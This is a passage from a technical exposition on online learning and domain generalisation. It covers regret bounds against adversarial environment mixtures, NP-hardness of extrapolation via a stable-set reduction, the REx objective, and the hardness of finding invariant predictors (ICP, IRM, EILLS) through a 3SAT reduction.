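If no slope the player encounters exceeds G, its regret is at most G²/(2σ_min) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), which also grows like log t. The bound holds even against an adversary who can choose any strongly convex loss with slopes up to G. Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues prove in *Optimal Strategies and Minimax Lower Bounds for Online Convex Games* that follow-the-leader is exactly optimal against such an adversary. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the player cannot improve the growth rate even if it knows that every loss will be a mixture of a few known functions.

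How fast regret grows with the number of rounds T depends on the curvature of the losses. Suppose that β lies between −1 and 1 and that the risks in two environments are the straight lines 1 + β and 1 − β. The adversary starts with a mixture weighted slightly towards the first environment, then alternates between the two, starting with the second. Follow-the-leader jumps between the ends of the interval and loses 2 per round, while β = 0 loses 1, so its regret grows in proportion to T. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes the same failure for linear losses in general. With curved losses, the leader moves by only about 1/t in round t, so the adversary cannot keep forcing it from one end of the interval to the other. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) lists matching upper and lower bounds of order log T for strongly convex losses, but of order √T for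 losses that are merely smooth.

### A worked example with two environments

Let β lie between −1 and 1, and let the risks in the two environments be ½(β − 1)² and ½(β + 1)². The first risk is smallest at β = 1 and the second at β = −1. Every mixture of the environments has risk ½(β − y)² plus a constant, for some y between −1 and 1. The constant does not depend on β, so it cancels in the regret.

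The slopes of the two risks at β are β − 1 and β + 1. At β = 0 both slopes have size 1, and at any other β one is steeper, so g = 1. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so σ_min = σ_max = 1. After 1,000 rounds, the theorem's lower bound on regret is log(1,000)/16, or about 0.43. The steepest possible slope is 2, so the upper bound for ERM is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 15.

The true value lies between these bounds and can be calculated for this game. Koolen, Malek and Bartlett solve a family of games that includes this one in *Efficient Minimax Strategies for Square Loss Games*. Their upper bound on the best achievable regret is (1 + ln T)/2, which is 3.95 for T = 1,000 rounds, and their exact recurrence gives about 2.7.

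ERM does somewhat worse than that. Here it plays the average of all previous values of y. If it starts at 0 and the adversary alternates between the two environments, its regret after 1,000 rounds is about 4.7. The optimal strategy of Koolen and colleagues also uses the average but shrinks it towards zero, especially early on. After one round with y = 1, ERM plays 1, while the optimal strategy for a 1,000-round game plays about 0.14.

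Rosenfeld and colleagues call ERM "minimax-optimal" for interpolation, which is true of its regret's growth rate but not of its exact regret. The exact result of Abernethy and colleagues does not apply here because their adversary has more freedom. It is limited only in the slope at the player's current choice, so it can place a loss function's minimum outside the interval from −1 to 1. ERM has higher regret than the optimal strategy but, unlike that strategy, does not need to know the number of rounds in advance.

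The example also shows that low regret doesn't imply low loss. Against the alternating adversary, ERM's average regret is below 0.005 per round. But the best fixed choice, β = 0, loses 0.5 in every round, so ERM loses about 0.505 per round on average.

### The game leaves out the cost of estimating risks

These bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of environments. They assume that after each round the player knows the new environment's risk exactly for every β, as if each hospital had supplied infinitely many records. A developer has to estimate these risks from finite samples, which adds error that the bounds don't include.

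Research on multi-distribution learning studies how many examples the one-shot game requires. The learner may draw examples from k distributions and wants a worst-case risk within ε of the best that any single predictor in its class can achieve. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs about (d + k)/ε² examples in total for a class of VC dimension d, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. The algorithm chooses which distribution to sample next as it runs, and it uses the class only through an ERM routine. For 100 hospitals, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2 million records. The algorithm outputs a random choice among predictors. If the developer needs a single predictor from the class, some problems require about dk/ε² examples, or 100 million records in the hospital example.

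Sharing data between hospitals helps less when some labels are wrong. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, assume that one rule in the class is best for every distribution but that random errors corrupt a bounded share of the labels. For a single distribution, about d/ε examples are still enough despite this noise. For k distributions, the learner also needs about k × min(1/ε², d/ε) examples, because it must check that its predictor is nearly optimal for each one. With the same 100 hospitals, the total rises from about 20,000 records without noise to about a million with it, which is no better than learning each hospital separately.

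Interpolation can also be computationally hard when the loss is not convex. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows this for the error rate when the learner must output a single, non-random classifier. The proof starts from n lists of patients, which may overlap, and makes two environments from each list, one where every patient has the disease and one where none does. Tossing a coin for each diagnosis gives an error of exactly one half in every environment. A fixed classifier can match this only if it calls exactly half of the patients on every list ill. It is NP-hard to distinguish lists that allow such a division from lists where every division leaves some list out of balance by an amount of order √n. So unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, no learner can always find a nearly optimal fixed classifier in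 polynomial time, even if it knows all the distributions and has an efficient ERM routine.

The proof requires the probability of disease given the same record to differ between environments. If that probability is the same everywhere, as under covariate shift, and the number of possible records is finite, Larsen and colleagues can efficiently turn a randomised predictor into a deterministic one. In the game of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the player never needs to randomise when the loss is convex in β, because in every environment the average of several parameter settings has a risk no higher than a random choice among them.

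## Why is it NP-hard to extrapolate beyond mixtures of environments?

Interpolation is computationally easy because mixtures of convex risks are also convex. Rosenfeld and colleagues also analyse the repeated game when the adversary can play bounded affine combinations of environments, with weights as low as −α. If the adversary sees each of the player's moves before responding, it can force regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. If the adversary must fix its whole sequence in advance, the player can achieve low regret, but doing so is NP-hard. Even with unlimited computing time, the player's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T, compared with log T for mixtures.

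### A negative weight can reverse the curvature

The curvature of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the curvatures. If, in some direction, the risk at one hospital has curvature 1 and the risk at another has curvature 3, an even mixture has curvature 2. Weights of 2 and −1 give a curvature of 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the combined function bends downwards where both risks bend upwards. Following the slope of such a function downhill may lead to a valley that is not the lowest.

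Whether this happens depends on α and on how much the curvatures differ. Two environments are safe if, in every direction, neither curvature is more than (1 + α)/α times the other. This factor is 2 for α = 1 and 11 for α = 0.1. For E environments whose curvatures all lie between σ_min and σ_max, it is enough that

(E − 1) × α × (σ_max − σ_min) < σ_min.

Every allowed combination is then strongly convex, and follow-the-leader keeps its logarithmic regret, so a developer who extrapolates only slightly from similar environments avoids the hardness. The theorems cover every positive α because the environments are chosen after α is fixed, and their curvatures can be made to differ enough for the problem to be hard.

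### An adversary that sees each move forces linear regret

A game with one parameter shows how much an adversary gains by moving second. Let α = 1, let β lie between −2 and 2, and let the risks in the two environments be f₁ = β² and f₂ = β⁴ + ½β². Both risks are strongly convex and have their minimum at β = 0. The adversary may play either f₁ or the combination 2f₁ − f₂ = 1.5β² − β⁴. This combination is 0 at β = 0, rises slightly on both sides, and then falls to −10 at β = ±2.

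In the proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the adversary responds to each choice as follows:

- If β is strictly between −1 and 1, it plays 2f₁ − f₂, and the player's loss is at least 0.
- Otherwise it plays f₁, and the player's loss is at least 1.

Suppose the adversary plays 2f₁ − f₂ in a rounds and f₁ in the other b rounds. If a ≤ T/2, the fixed choice β = 0 would have had zero loss, while the player lost at least b ≥ T/2. If a > T/2, the fixed choice β = 2 would have had a total loss of −10a + 4b < −3T, while the player's total is at least 0. The regret is at least T/2 in both cases. The player can never incur the loss of −10, because the adversary switches to f₁ whenever β is near 2.

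Choosing β at random helps when both sides move at the same time, but not when the adversary sees the chosen value before it moves. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) analyses games with simultaneous moves and shows that only a randomised player can bring its average regret to zero. A deterministic player gains nothing from moving simultaneously, because an adversary that knows its algorithm can simulate it and work out the harmful sequence before the game begins.

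According to Suggala and Netrapalli, an algorithm that works against a sequence fixed in advance also works against an adversary that reacts to earlier moves. The adversary's decisive advantage in the example is therefore that it sees the current move. A fraudster who can test a deployed detector has this advantage, but a hospital's patient population normally does not change in response to a diagnostic model. For their other two theorems, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume an oblivious adversary, which must choose its whole sequence before the game.

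### Low regret would solve the stable-set problem

The NP-hardness proof starts from the problem of finding the size γ of the largest stable set in a graph. A graph consists of vertices, some pairs of which are neighbours, and a stable set is a set of vertices that contains no two neighbours. For example, if the vertices are drugs and neighbours are drugs that interact dangerously, a stable set is a combination that is safe to take together. Finding γ is NP-hard, but Rosenfeld and colleagues use Håstad's stronger theorem that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate γ to within a factor of |V|^(1/2 − ε) for any ε > 0, where |V| is the number of vertices.

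Motzkin and Straus turned this search for a set into a minimisation over weights. Let β give each vertex a non-negative weight, with all the weights summing to one. Let I be the identity matrix, and let A be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. De Klerk, Laurent and Sun (2013), in *An alternative proof of a PTAS for fixed-degree polynomial optimization*, give the formula in this form:

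1/γ = min over β of βᵀ(I + A)β.

If we draw two vertices independently, with probabilities given by β, then βᵀ(I + A)β is the probability that they are the same or neighbours. If β spreads its weight equally over a stable set of s vertices, the two can't be neighbours, so this probability is 1/s. The largest stable set has γ vertices, so the minimum is at most 1/γ.

It cannot be lower. Suppose β puts weight on two neighbours, and we move an amount t from one to the other. The matrix I contributes 2t² and A contributes −2t², so the change in the expression is linear in t. Moving weight in at least one of the two directions therefore does not increase the expression, and we can continue until one of the neighbours has no weight left. Repeating this leaves weight only on a stable set. The expression is then the sum of the squared weights, which is at least 1/s if the set has s vertices, and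 so at least 1/γ. *Lecture 4* (2016), a set of lecture notes, uses a similar shift to prove the equivalent formula for cliques, which are sets of vertices that are all neighbours.

Rosenfeld and colleagues turn any graph into a game with two environments:

1. The risks are f₁(β) = βᵀ(|V|I + A)β/(1 + α) and f₂(β) = (|V| − 1)‖β‖²/α, where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Both are strongly convex. A vertex has at most |V| − 1 neighbours, so the term |V|I outweighs any downward curvature that A contributes.
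2. The adversary plays (1 + α)f₁ − αf₂ in every round. The surplus multiples of ‖β‖² cancel, which leaves exactly βᵀ(I + A)β.
3. The best fixed choice loses 1/γ per round, or T/γ in total. Suppose a polynomial-time player can bring its regret down to T/|V| within a number of rounds polynomial in |V|. Since γ is at most |V|, this regret is at most T/γ, so the player's total loss L lies between T/γ and 2T/γ.
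4. T/L then lies between γ/2 and γ. Anyone who runs the player and adds up its losses can approximate γ to within a factor of two in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P equals NP.

### The reduction on a ring of five vertices

In a ring of five vertices, each a neighbour of the two beside it, the largest stable set has two vertices. With α = 1, the risks are f₁ = ½βᵀ(5I + A)β and f₂ = 4‖β‖², and the adversary plays 2f₁ − f₂.

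Equal weights of 0.2 minimise f₁, f₂ and every mixture of them. These functions are convex, and rotating the ring does not change them. Averaging any β over its five rotations gives equal weights, whose risk is therefore no higher than that of β.

| Choice of β | f₁ | f₂ | Even mixture | 2f₁ − f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights on all five vertices** | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **Half on each of two non-neighbours** | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.625 | 0.50 |
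| **All weight on one vertex** | 2.50 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 1.00 |

A developer who has prepared for every mixture uses equal weights and loses 0.6 per round, when a loss of 0.5 is possible. Over 10,000 rounds, the extra loss adds up to 1,000. The best choice for the extrapolation has a higher risk in both training environments, so a developer who looked at either one alone would have no reason to prefer it.

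A player can improve by learning from the new rounds. Suppose the adversary plays f₁ and f₂ once each and 2f₁ − f₂ from then on. For the first nine rounds of the new loss, the total of all past losses remains convex, and follow-the-leader keeps playing equal weights. After the tenth, equal weights no longer minimise the total, and the player has to minimise a non-convex function. It can do this for five vertices by checking all 32 subsets, but 100 vertices have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to check.

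### All the difficulty lies in the optimisation

The adversary in this proof repeats the same loss in every round, so the player knows the loss completely after the first round. With unlimited computing time, it would minimise the loss once and play the result in every later round. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the player's total regret would stay below 1. For such a player, this instance is easier than interpolation, where worst-case regret grows without limit.

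The proof also needs regret to become small relative to T after polynomially many rounds. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that this follows from the definition of sublinear regret, but it is an extra condition. Regret of T/log₂T is sublinear, yet it only falls to T/|V| after 2^|V| rounds. On the hard instance, a player can even achieve sublinear regret with little work per round by testing one subset of vertices each round and playing equal weights on the largest stable set found so far. The player's regret never exceeds 2^|V|, however long the game lasts. It is NP-hard to achieve a useful guarantee, such as regret of at most |V|³√T, which becomes small relative to T within polynomially many rounds.

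The difficulty also depends on how small the regret must be. De Klerk and colleagues analyse a grid search that tries every β whose weights are multiples of 1/r and keeps the best. For quadratic functions, its error is at most 1/r of the difference between the function's highest and lowest values. The stable-set loss never exceeds 1, so for 100 vertices and r = 4, about 4.4 million evaluations guarantee an average regret of at most 0.25. To guarantee 0.01 this way, the player would need about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ evaluations.

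For any fixed accuracy ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of vertices n. *A Unifying Framework for Quasi-Polynomial Optimization of Fixed-degree Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) gives it as n^O(1/ε). It cannot also be polynomial in 1/ε unless P equals NP, as *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2018) notes for the equivalent maximisation problem. The reduction uses an average regret of 1/|V|. Håstad's theorem would also allow a regret slightly below 1/√|V|, but not a constant such as 0.25.

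This particular instance is therefore tractable if a fixed error is allowed, partly because the weights only have to be non-negative and sum to one. According to Bernasconi and colleagues, minimising a quadratic function under further linear constraints on the weights can encode problems that have no polynomial-time approximation scheme, assuming standard complexity hypotheses. Such a scheme runs in polynomial time for every fixed accuracy.

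### Random noise and an optimisation oracle give regret of order √T

If we ignore the cost of optimisation, a noisy version of ERM called follow-the-perturbed-leader does well against an oblivious adversary. In each round, the player draws a random vector σ and chooses the β that minimises the sum of past losses minus σᵀβ. Suggala and Netrapalli prove that its average regret is of order d^1.5/√T for d parameters, provided the parameters and the slopes of the losses are bounded. Earlier work had only guaranteed a rate of T^(−1/3). For T = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 0.046 to 0.01 per round.

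The noise keeps the player's choices stable. A player that could include the current loss in its total before choosing would have almost no regret, so the regret depends mainly on how far one additional loss moves the choice. Without noise, a small change in the total can move the choice from one low point of the total loss to another far away.

With a single parameter, a larger σ always moves the choice to the right. Increasing σ by more than the steepest possible slope of a loss outweighs any effect of one additional loss. As functions of σ, the choices before and after that loss therefore differ by little more than a sideways shift. Since the choice stays within a bounded range, the two must be close for most values of σ. More noise makes the choices more stable but worse, and balancing these effects gives the rate of 1/√T.

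Each round calls an optimisation oracle, a routine that approximately minimises a non-convex function. The oracle must be very accurate: for T = 10,000, part of its allowed error is of order 0.01 on a sum of up to 10,000 losses. By the NP-hardness theorem, no oracle this accurate can be efficient on the stable-set loss unless P = NP. Suggala and Netrapalli defend assuming such an oracle by observing that simple methods such as stochastic gradient descent seem to find nearly optimal parameters for deep networks reasonably fast. This is evidence about losses that arise in practice, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case.

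Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that no player can improve on √T regret, even against an oblivious adversary. They start from prediction with expert advice, where a player hears several forecasts each round and tries to do almost as well as the best forecaster. Worst-case regret in that problem is known to be at least of order √T. In their reduction, f₁ contains the forecasting loss plus a multiple of ‖β‖², and subtracting f₂ removes the extra term. However, their f₁ changes over time because it depends on the current round's forecasts, which does not fit the game, where environments are fixed.

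A small example gives the same bound with fixed environments. Let α = 1, let β lie between −1 and 1, and let three environments have the risks

R₁ = ½(β + ½)², R₂ = ½(β − ½)² and R₃ = β².

Then 2R₁ − R₃ = ¼ + β and 2R₂ − R₃ = ¼ − β. Before the game, the adversary tosses a coin for each round to decide which of these two losses to play. The player's expected loss is ¼ per round whatever it does. The best fixed choice in hindsight is one end of the interval, and its total loss is below T/4 by the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which averages about 0.8√T. So at least one sequence of tosses forces at least that much regret, or about 80 for T = 10,000.

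These losses are linear, and so easy to minimise, because the negative weight has cancelled the curvature without reversing it. Cancelling the curvature is enough to raise regret from log T to √T, but the NP-hardness requires reversing it. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that extending the analysis to all convex losses might eliminate the statistical gap, which makes sense because linear risks already lead to √T regret without negative weights.

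The following table ignores constants and compares the two growth rates.

| | Mixtures: log T | Bounded affine combinations: √T |
|---|---|---|
| **Regret after 10,000 rounds** | 9.2 | 100 |
| **Average per round** | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| **Rounds until the average is 0.01** | about 650 | 10,000 |
| **Rounds until the average is 0.001** | about 9,100 | 1,000,000 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues call this gap "not too large". To reach an average regret of ε, the player needs about 1/ε² rounds, compared with about 1/ε times a logarithm for mixtures. The number of rounds roughly squares but stays polynomial, whereas no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the optimisation unless P equals NP. The statistical gap is modest by the standards of complexity theory, but a developer who needs a new hospital for each round would still notice the difference between 650 and 10,000 rounds.

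### The hard combinations are not populations

Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that bounded affine combinations can be signed measures. But their game also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in β for each example, and one can argue from this that the hard combinations never correspond to real populations.

The argument needs one fact: if the loss ℓ(β, z) is convex in β for every example z, the risk is convex under every probability distribution Q. To prove it, take any two parameter settings β and β′ and any s between 0 and 1. For every z,

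ℓ(sβ + (1 − s)β′, z) ≤ s × ℓ(β, z) + (1 − s) × ℓ(β′, z).

Averaging both sides over Q preserves the inequality because probabilities are never negative. The risk under Q is therefore convex by definition.

So if a combination of risks is not convex, the corresponding combination of environments must give negative weight to some examples. This makes it a signed measure, which cannot be the distribution of any population. If an extrapolation is still a distribution, like the earlier population with 50 per cent smokers, its risk is convex. If the loss also has curvature of at least σ and slopes of at most G on every example, so does the risk under every distribution. The logarithmic regret bound for follow-the-leader then holds for any sequence of distributions, however far outside the range of the training ones, so these extrapolations are as easy as mixtures.

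Both hard examples fail this test because they produce negative mean squared errors, which are impossible. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a regression task in which β² and β⁴ + ½β² are mean squared errors. At β = 2, the adversary's combination then has a mean squared error of −10. The ring's risks f₁ and f₂ can also be the mean squared errors of a linear predictor with coefficients β when the correct output is always 0. Under 2f₁ − f₂, the coefficients (1, −1, 1, −1, 0) would have a mean squared error of −2.

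The argument is weaker for losses that are convex but not strongly convex on each example. Suppose a model has one parameter for smokers and another for non-smokers, and the training hospitals have 75 and 50 per cent smokers. Weights of 2 and −1 give a population of only smokers. This is a genuine distribution, but its risk does not depend on the parameter for non-smokers, so it is not strongly convex. Efficient methods still work for convex losses, but the guarantee can weaken from log T to √T.

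The argument fails for losses that are not convex on each example, as in neural networks. The ring's risks can then come from two kinds of patient, with loss βᵀ(I + A)β on kind A and 4‖β‖² on kind B. A hospital with equal numbers of both has risk f₁, one with only kind B has risk f₂, and one with only kind A has risk 2f₁ − f₂. The same construction works for any graph. Both training risks are convex and the test population is real, yet minimising the risk on that population is NP-hard. The loss for kind A is contrived, but the example shows that the objection depends on the model and does not apply to extrapolation in general.

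Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves doubt that reweighting environments is the right model. They think it may suit shifts between subpopulations but possibly not extrapolation to new domains in general. Part of their reason is that ERM or its noisy variant is optimal in the model for both tasks, while ERM often fails in practice.

### Negative weights can still define a training objective

A defender of REx can reply that the combinations are meant to make the training risks more equal, not to describe future populations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that they may be "quasiprobability" distributions, and it proves that equalizing these risks can identify causes. Suppose the environments in a linear causal model include three different interventions on each input, each fixing that input at a chosen value. A linear predictor with exactly equal squared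 error in all the environments must then use the true causal coefficients.

This reply answers the objection about signed measures, but it makes the optimisation problem more relevant, because the developer has to minimise the objective. On the ring with α = 1, the one-shot REx objective is the larger of 2f₁ − f₂ and 2f₂ − f₁. Equal weights give 0.6 and 0.9. No other choice can bring the larger value below 0.9, because equal weights minimise 2f₂ − f₁, so the problem is easy in this case.

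Now suppose random errors in the first environment's recorded outcomes add 1.5 to its mean squared error for every β. Its risk is then never below that of the second environment, and the REx objective becomes βᵀ(I + A)β + 3. For a general graph, an added error of |V|/2 − 1 has the same effect, so minimising the REx objective exactly is NP-hard even for a linear predictor with squared loss.

Developers who use REx with neural networks run gradient descent without any guarantee of reaching the minimum. The variance version of REx worked well on the coloured digits, but its advantage did not carry over to standard benchmarks. On four datasets from DomainBed, a suite for comparing domain generalisation methods, its accuracy was within one percentage point of ERM's (52.1, 77.9, 85.8 and 66.7 per cent, against 52.0, 77.4, 85.7 and 67.5 per cent for ERM).

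## How hard is it to find a relationship that holds in every environment?

Equalising the training risks, as REx does, is an indirect way to make a predictor ignore patterns that hold only in some environments. A more direct way is to find an invariant set, meaning a set of variables whose best predictor is the same in every environment, and predict from those variables alone. If such a set exists and the environments differ enough, the best estimator is about as accurate as ordinary regression. But the general methods that reach this accuracy search through all subsets of the variables, and finding an invariant set is NP-hard even for linear predictors and two environments.

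### Why an invariant predictor can extrapolate

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels by the animal's shape and the background colour. In one collection of photographs, 95 per cent of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. In a second collection, 70 per cent do. Colour helps in both collections, so ERM uses it. But if every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, colour always indicates the wrong animal, while shape is as informative as before.

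The drop from 95 to 70 per cent shows that colour is unreliable, because the best prediction from colour differs between the two collections. A single collection could not show this, since every set of variables is trivially invariant in one environment. Gu and colleagues point out that colour would still help wherever more than half of the animals stand on their usual background. An invariant predictor protects against the worst case, so a developer who expects only mild shifts may prefer to keep some of the unstable information.

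Causal models explain why invariant sets should exist. In a structural causal model, each variable depends on its direct causes and some noise, and an intervention changes the mechanism for one variable without affecting the others. If no intervention acts on the label itself, the label depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Haavelmo was the first to formalise this. The same paper cites Meinshausen's result that, in linear models, the predictor based on the direct causes is the only one with the lowest worst-case risk if interventions on all variables except the label can be arbitrarily strong. Such interventions can produce distributions far outside every mixture of the training environments, but they never produce signed measures.

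Sets other than the direct causes can also be invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, under two conditions on the environments, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes and nothing that the label influences, directly or indirectly. The direct causes are then the unique smallest invariant set.

### Three methods: ICP, IRM and EILLS

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP) in 2016. It tests every subset of the variables for invariance and outputs the variables that appear in every subset that passes. At a significance level of 5 per cent, the probability that the output contains only direct causes is at least 95 per cent, but the output is often empty.

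*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which X₁ is the only cause of the label and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. In the first environment, X₁ has variance 1 and the copying noise has variance 4. In the second, these numbers are swapped. The best coefficient on X₂ alone is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so X₂ is not invariant. But ICP fits a single regression to the pooled data, which gives a coefficient of 0.5, and then compares the residuals, which have the same distribution in both environments. ICP therefore accepts both {X₁} and {X₂}. Because these sets have no variable in common, it outputs nothing, even with unlimited data.

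Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the idea to learned features. It looks for a representation of the data for which the same final predictor is best in every environment. It can therefore be used on images, where no single pixel is a cause. But as Zhang and colleagues note, IRM does not always recover the causes, even in linear models, and in practice it depends on a heuristic non-convex optimisation.

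The environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS) estimator comes from Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σₑ Eₑ[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ × Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} × Σₑ (Eₑ[(Y − βᵀX)Xⱼ])²,

where Eₑ is the average in environment e and 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} equals 1 if the predictor uses variable j and 0 otherwise. The first part is the squared error that ERM would minimise. The second part penalises every variable in use that still correlates with the predictor's errors in some environment. In least squares, such a correlation means that different coefficients would do better there. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the same coefficients are best in every environment for the chosen variables. Using no variables at all would also make it zero, and the squared error is there to prevent that.

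### Ordinary accuracy through exhaustive search

EILLS needs the environments to differ enough. A variable is misleading if it is outside the invariant set but correlates, on average over the environments, with the part of the label that the invariant set leaves unexplained, as background colour does. The identification condition requires that, for every set containing a misleading variable, the best coefficients differ between at least two environments.

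Gu and colleagues report that EILLS attains the optimal error rate for linear regression under this condition. Learning which relationships are stable then requires no more data than learning correlations, apart from constant factors.

The computation is much harder. The penalty depends on which coefficients are zero, so the proposed algorithm solves a separate quadratic problem for each of the 2ᵖ subsets of the p variables. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) calls this infeasible for even moderate p. In the experiments in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), ICP and EILLS each took over half an hour with 25 variables. If the time doubles with each additional variable, 50 variables would take at least 1,900 years.

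Testing for invariance is also unreliable when data are limited. In controlled experiments, Patel found that two natural test designs were severely miscalibrated, and even the test he selected rejected invariant sets too often.

### How many environments are enough?

The answer depends on what the environments have in common. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, assume very little. They draw environments at random, let the labelling vary between them, and compare the learner with the best classifier for the average environment. Even if the learner knows each of its E training environments perfectly, its worst-case expected excess error is at least

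c × min((m − 1)/(Eh), √((m − 1)/E)).

Here c is a constant, m is the number of possible inputs, and h, between 0 and 1, measures how far the random labelling is from a coin toss. The bound applies to classes whose VC dimension is at least m, when E is at least that dimension. When h is very small, reaching an excess error of ε requires on the order of (m − 1)/ε² environments. For 101 possible inputs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 environments, ignoring the constant, while the datasets in DomainBed have at most six.

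The same paper also trained nine algorithms on coloured digits with different numbers of environments. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0 per cent with 4 environments to 72.3 with 10 and 74.4 with 192, while IRM's rose from 55.0 to 66.9 and 72.9. A classifier that uses only shape can again reach at most 75 per cent. However, this experiment measures interpolation, because the share of digits whose colour matches their label was uniformly random in the training environments and one half in the test environment, which is the middle of the training range. With many environments, colour and label are nearly uncorrelated in the pooled data, so even ERM learns to ignore colour.

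Far fewer environments are enough if some features are exactly invariant. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, study a model with a few invariant features and dₛ spurious ones. Given the label, each group follows a normal distribution, and only the spurious group's distribution varies between environments. In the test environments, the average relationship between the spurious features and the label is reversed.

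ERM and IRM can both fail when the number of training environments is at most dₛ, the number of spurious features. A learner can combine the spurious features into a new one whose relationship with the label is the same in all the training environments, and IRM cannot distinguish this feature from one that is invariant in every environment. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues divide the training environments into small groups. In each round, their algorithm keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose second moments match across one group, then continues with a new group. A spurious combination that matches in one group by accident is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining spurious dimensions, so about log dₛ environments are enough. If each round removed half, eliminating 1,000 spurious features would take about ten rounds.

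This guarantee assumes unlimited data from each environment and some randomness in how the spurious features vary. It limits the number of environments needed, but not the computing time. Chen and colleagues mention that a constant number of environments would suffice in their model, but only with an algorithm they consider extremely brittle because it depends so heavily on the model's details.

These results are compatible. The lower bound of Wang, Wu and Zhang allows the labelling to vary at random between environments, so there may be no invariant relationship to find. When there is an invariant predictor and the environments differ in the right way, two environments can be enough, however many variables there are.

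### A decision problem with two environments

Gu and colleagues asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the exhaustive search. They simplified the task as far as possible, because a proof that the simple version is hard also applies to harder ones. There are two environments and d input variables, all with mean zero. For each environment e, the algorithm receives the matrix Σ⁽ᵉ⁾ of the inputs' variances and covariances, and the vector u⁽ᵉ⁾ of their covariances with the label. For a set S of variables, the best linear coefficients are

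β⁽ᵉ'ˢ⁾ = (Σ⁽ᵉ⁾ restricted to S)⁻¹ × (u⁽ᵉ⁾ restricted to S).

The algorithm must decide whether there is a set S for which these coefficients are the same in both environments and not all zero.

Any single set is easy to check, since this only requires solving two systems of linear equations. The covariances are also exact, as if the developer had infinitely many records from both environments. So if the problem is hard, more data would not make it easier, although it does in the class of Blanc and colleagues.

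### The reduction from 3SAT

3SAT is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of logical variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", as in "v₁ is true, or v₂ is false, or v₅ is false". Gu and colleagues turn any formula with k clauses into two environments with d = 7k + 1 input variables.

The three conditions in a clause can hold or fail in eight combinations, seven of which satisfy the clause. The reduction creates one input variable for each satisfying combination of each clause, plus one for the whole formula, so a formula with nine clauses gives 64 variables.

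1. In the first environment, Σ⁽¹⁾ is the identity matrix, so all inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each has covariance 1 with the label. Whatever set S we choose, the best coefficients are therefore all 1.
2. S is then invariant exactly when coefficients of 1 are also best in the second environment. This requires that, for each variable in S, its variance and its covariances with the rest of S add up to its covariance with the label.
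3. In the second environment, every option has variance 5d = 320. Two options have covariance 1 if they conflict, meaning that they belong to the same clause or give some logical variable opposite values. Otherwise their covariance is 0. The extra variable has variance 320 and covariance ½ with every option.
4. The covariance with the label is 320.5 for each option and 324.5 for the extra variable.

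If S contains an option, that option's sum is 320, plus the number of chosen options that conflict with it, plus ½ if S contains the extra variable. The sum equals 320.5 only if S contains the extra variable and no chosen option conflicts with this one. The extra variable's sum is 320 plus ½ for each chosen option, which equals 324.5 only if S contains exactly nine options. Nine options without a conflict must come from nine different clauses and agree on every logical variable, so they describe an assignment that satisfies the formula. Conversely, each satisfying assignment picks one option per clause and gives an invariant set.

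The identity matrix determines the coefficients and turns a question about regressions into one about sums. It also shows that the problem remains hard even when the inputs are uncorrelated in one of the two environments. The extra variable ensures that every invariant set in this construction has exactly k + 1 variables, so a developer who has checked all smaller sets without success has learned nothing about whether an invariant set exists.

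### Hardness with a unique solution

The problem remains hard even when there is only one non-trivial invariant set and the data determine it. The reduction creates exactly one invariant set for each satisfying assignment, so a formula with a single solution becomes a problem that has a single non-trivial invariant set and therefore meets the identification condition of EILLS. Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1985 that 3SAT remains hard if the formula has at most one solution. Their reduction is randomised, so an efficient algorithm for the identifiable version would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

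Gu and colleagues also show that the problem remains NP-hard if each input correlates with only a constant number of others, or if the whole conditional distribution of the label must be invariant rather than just the coefficients.

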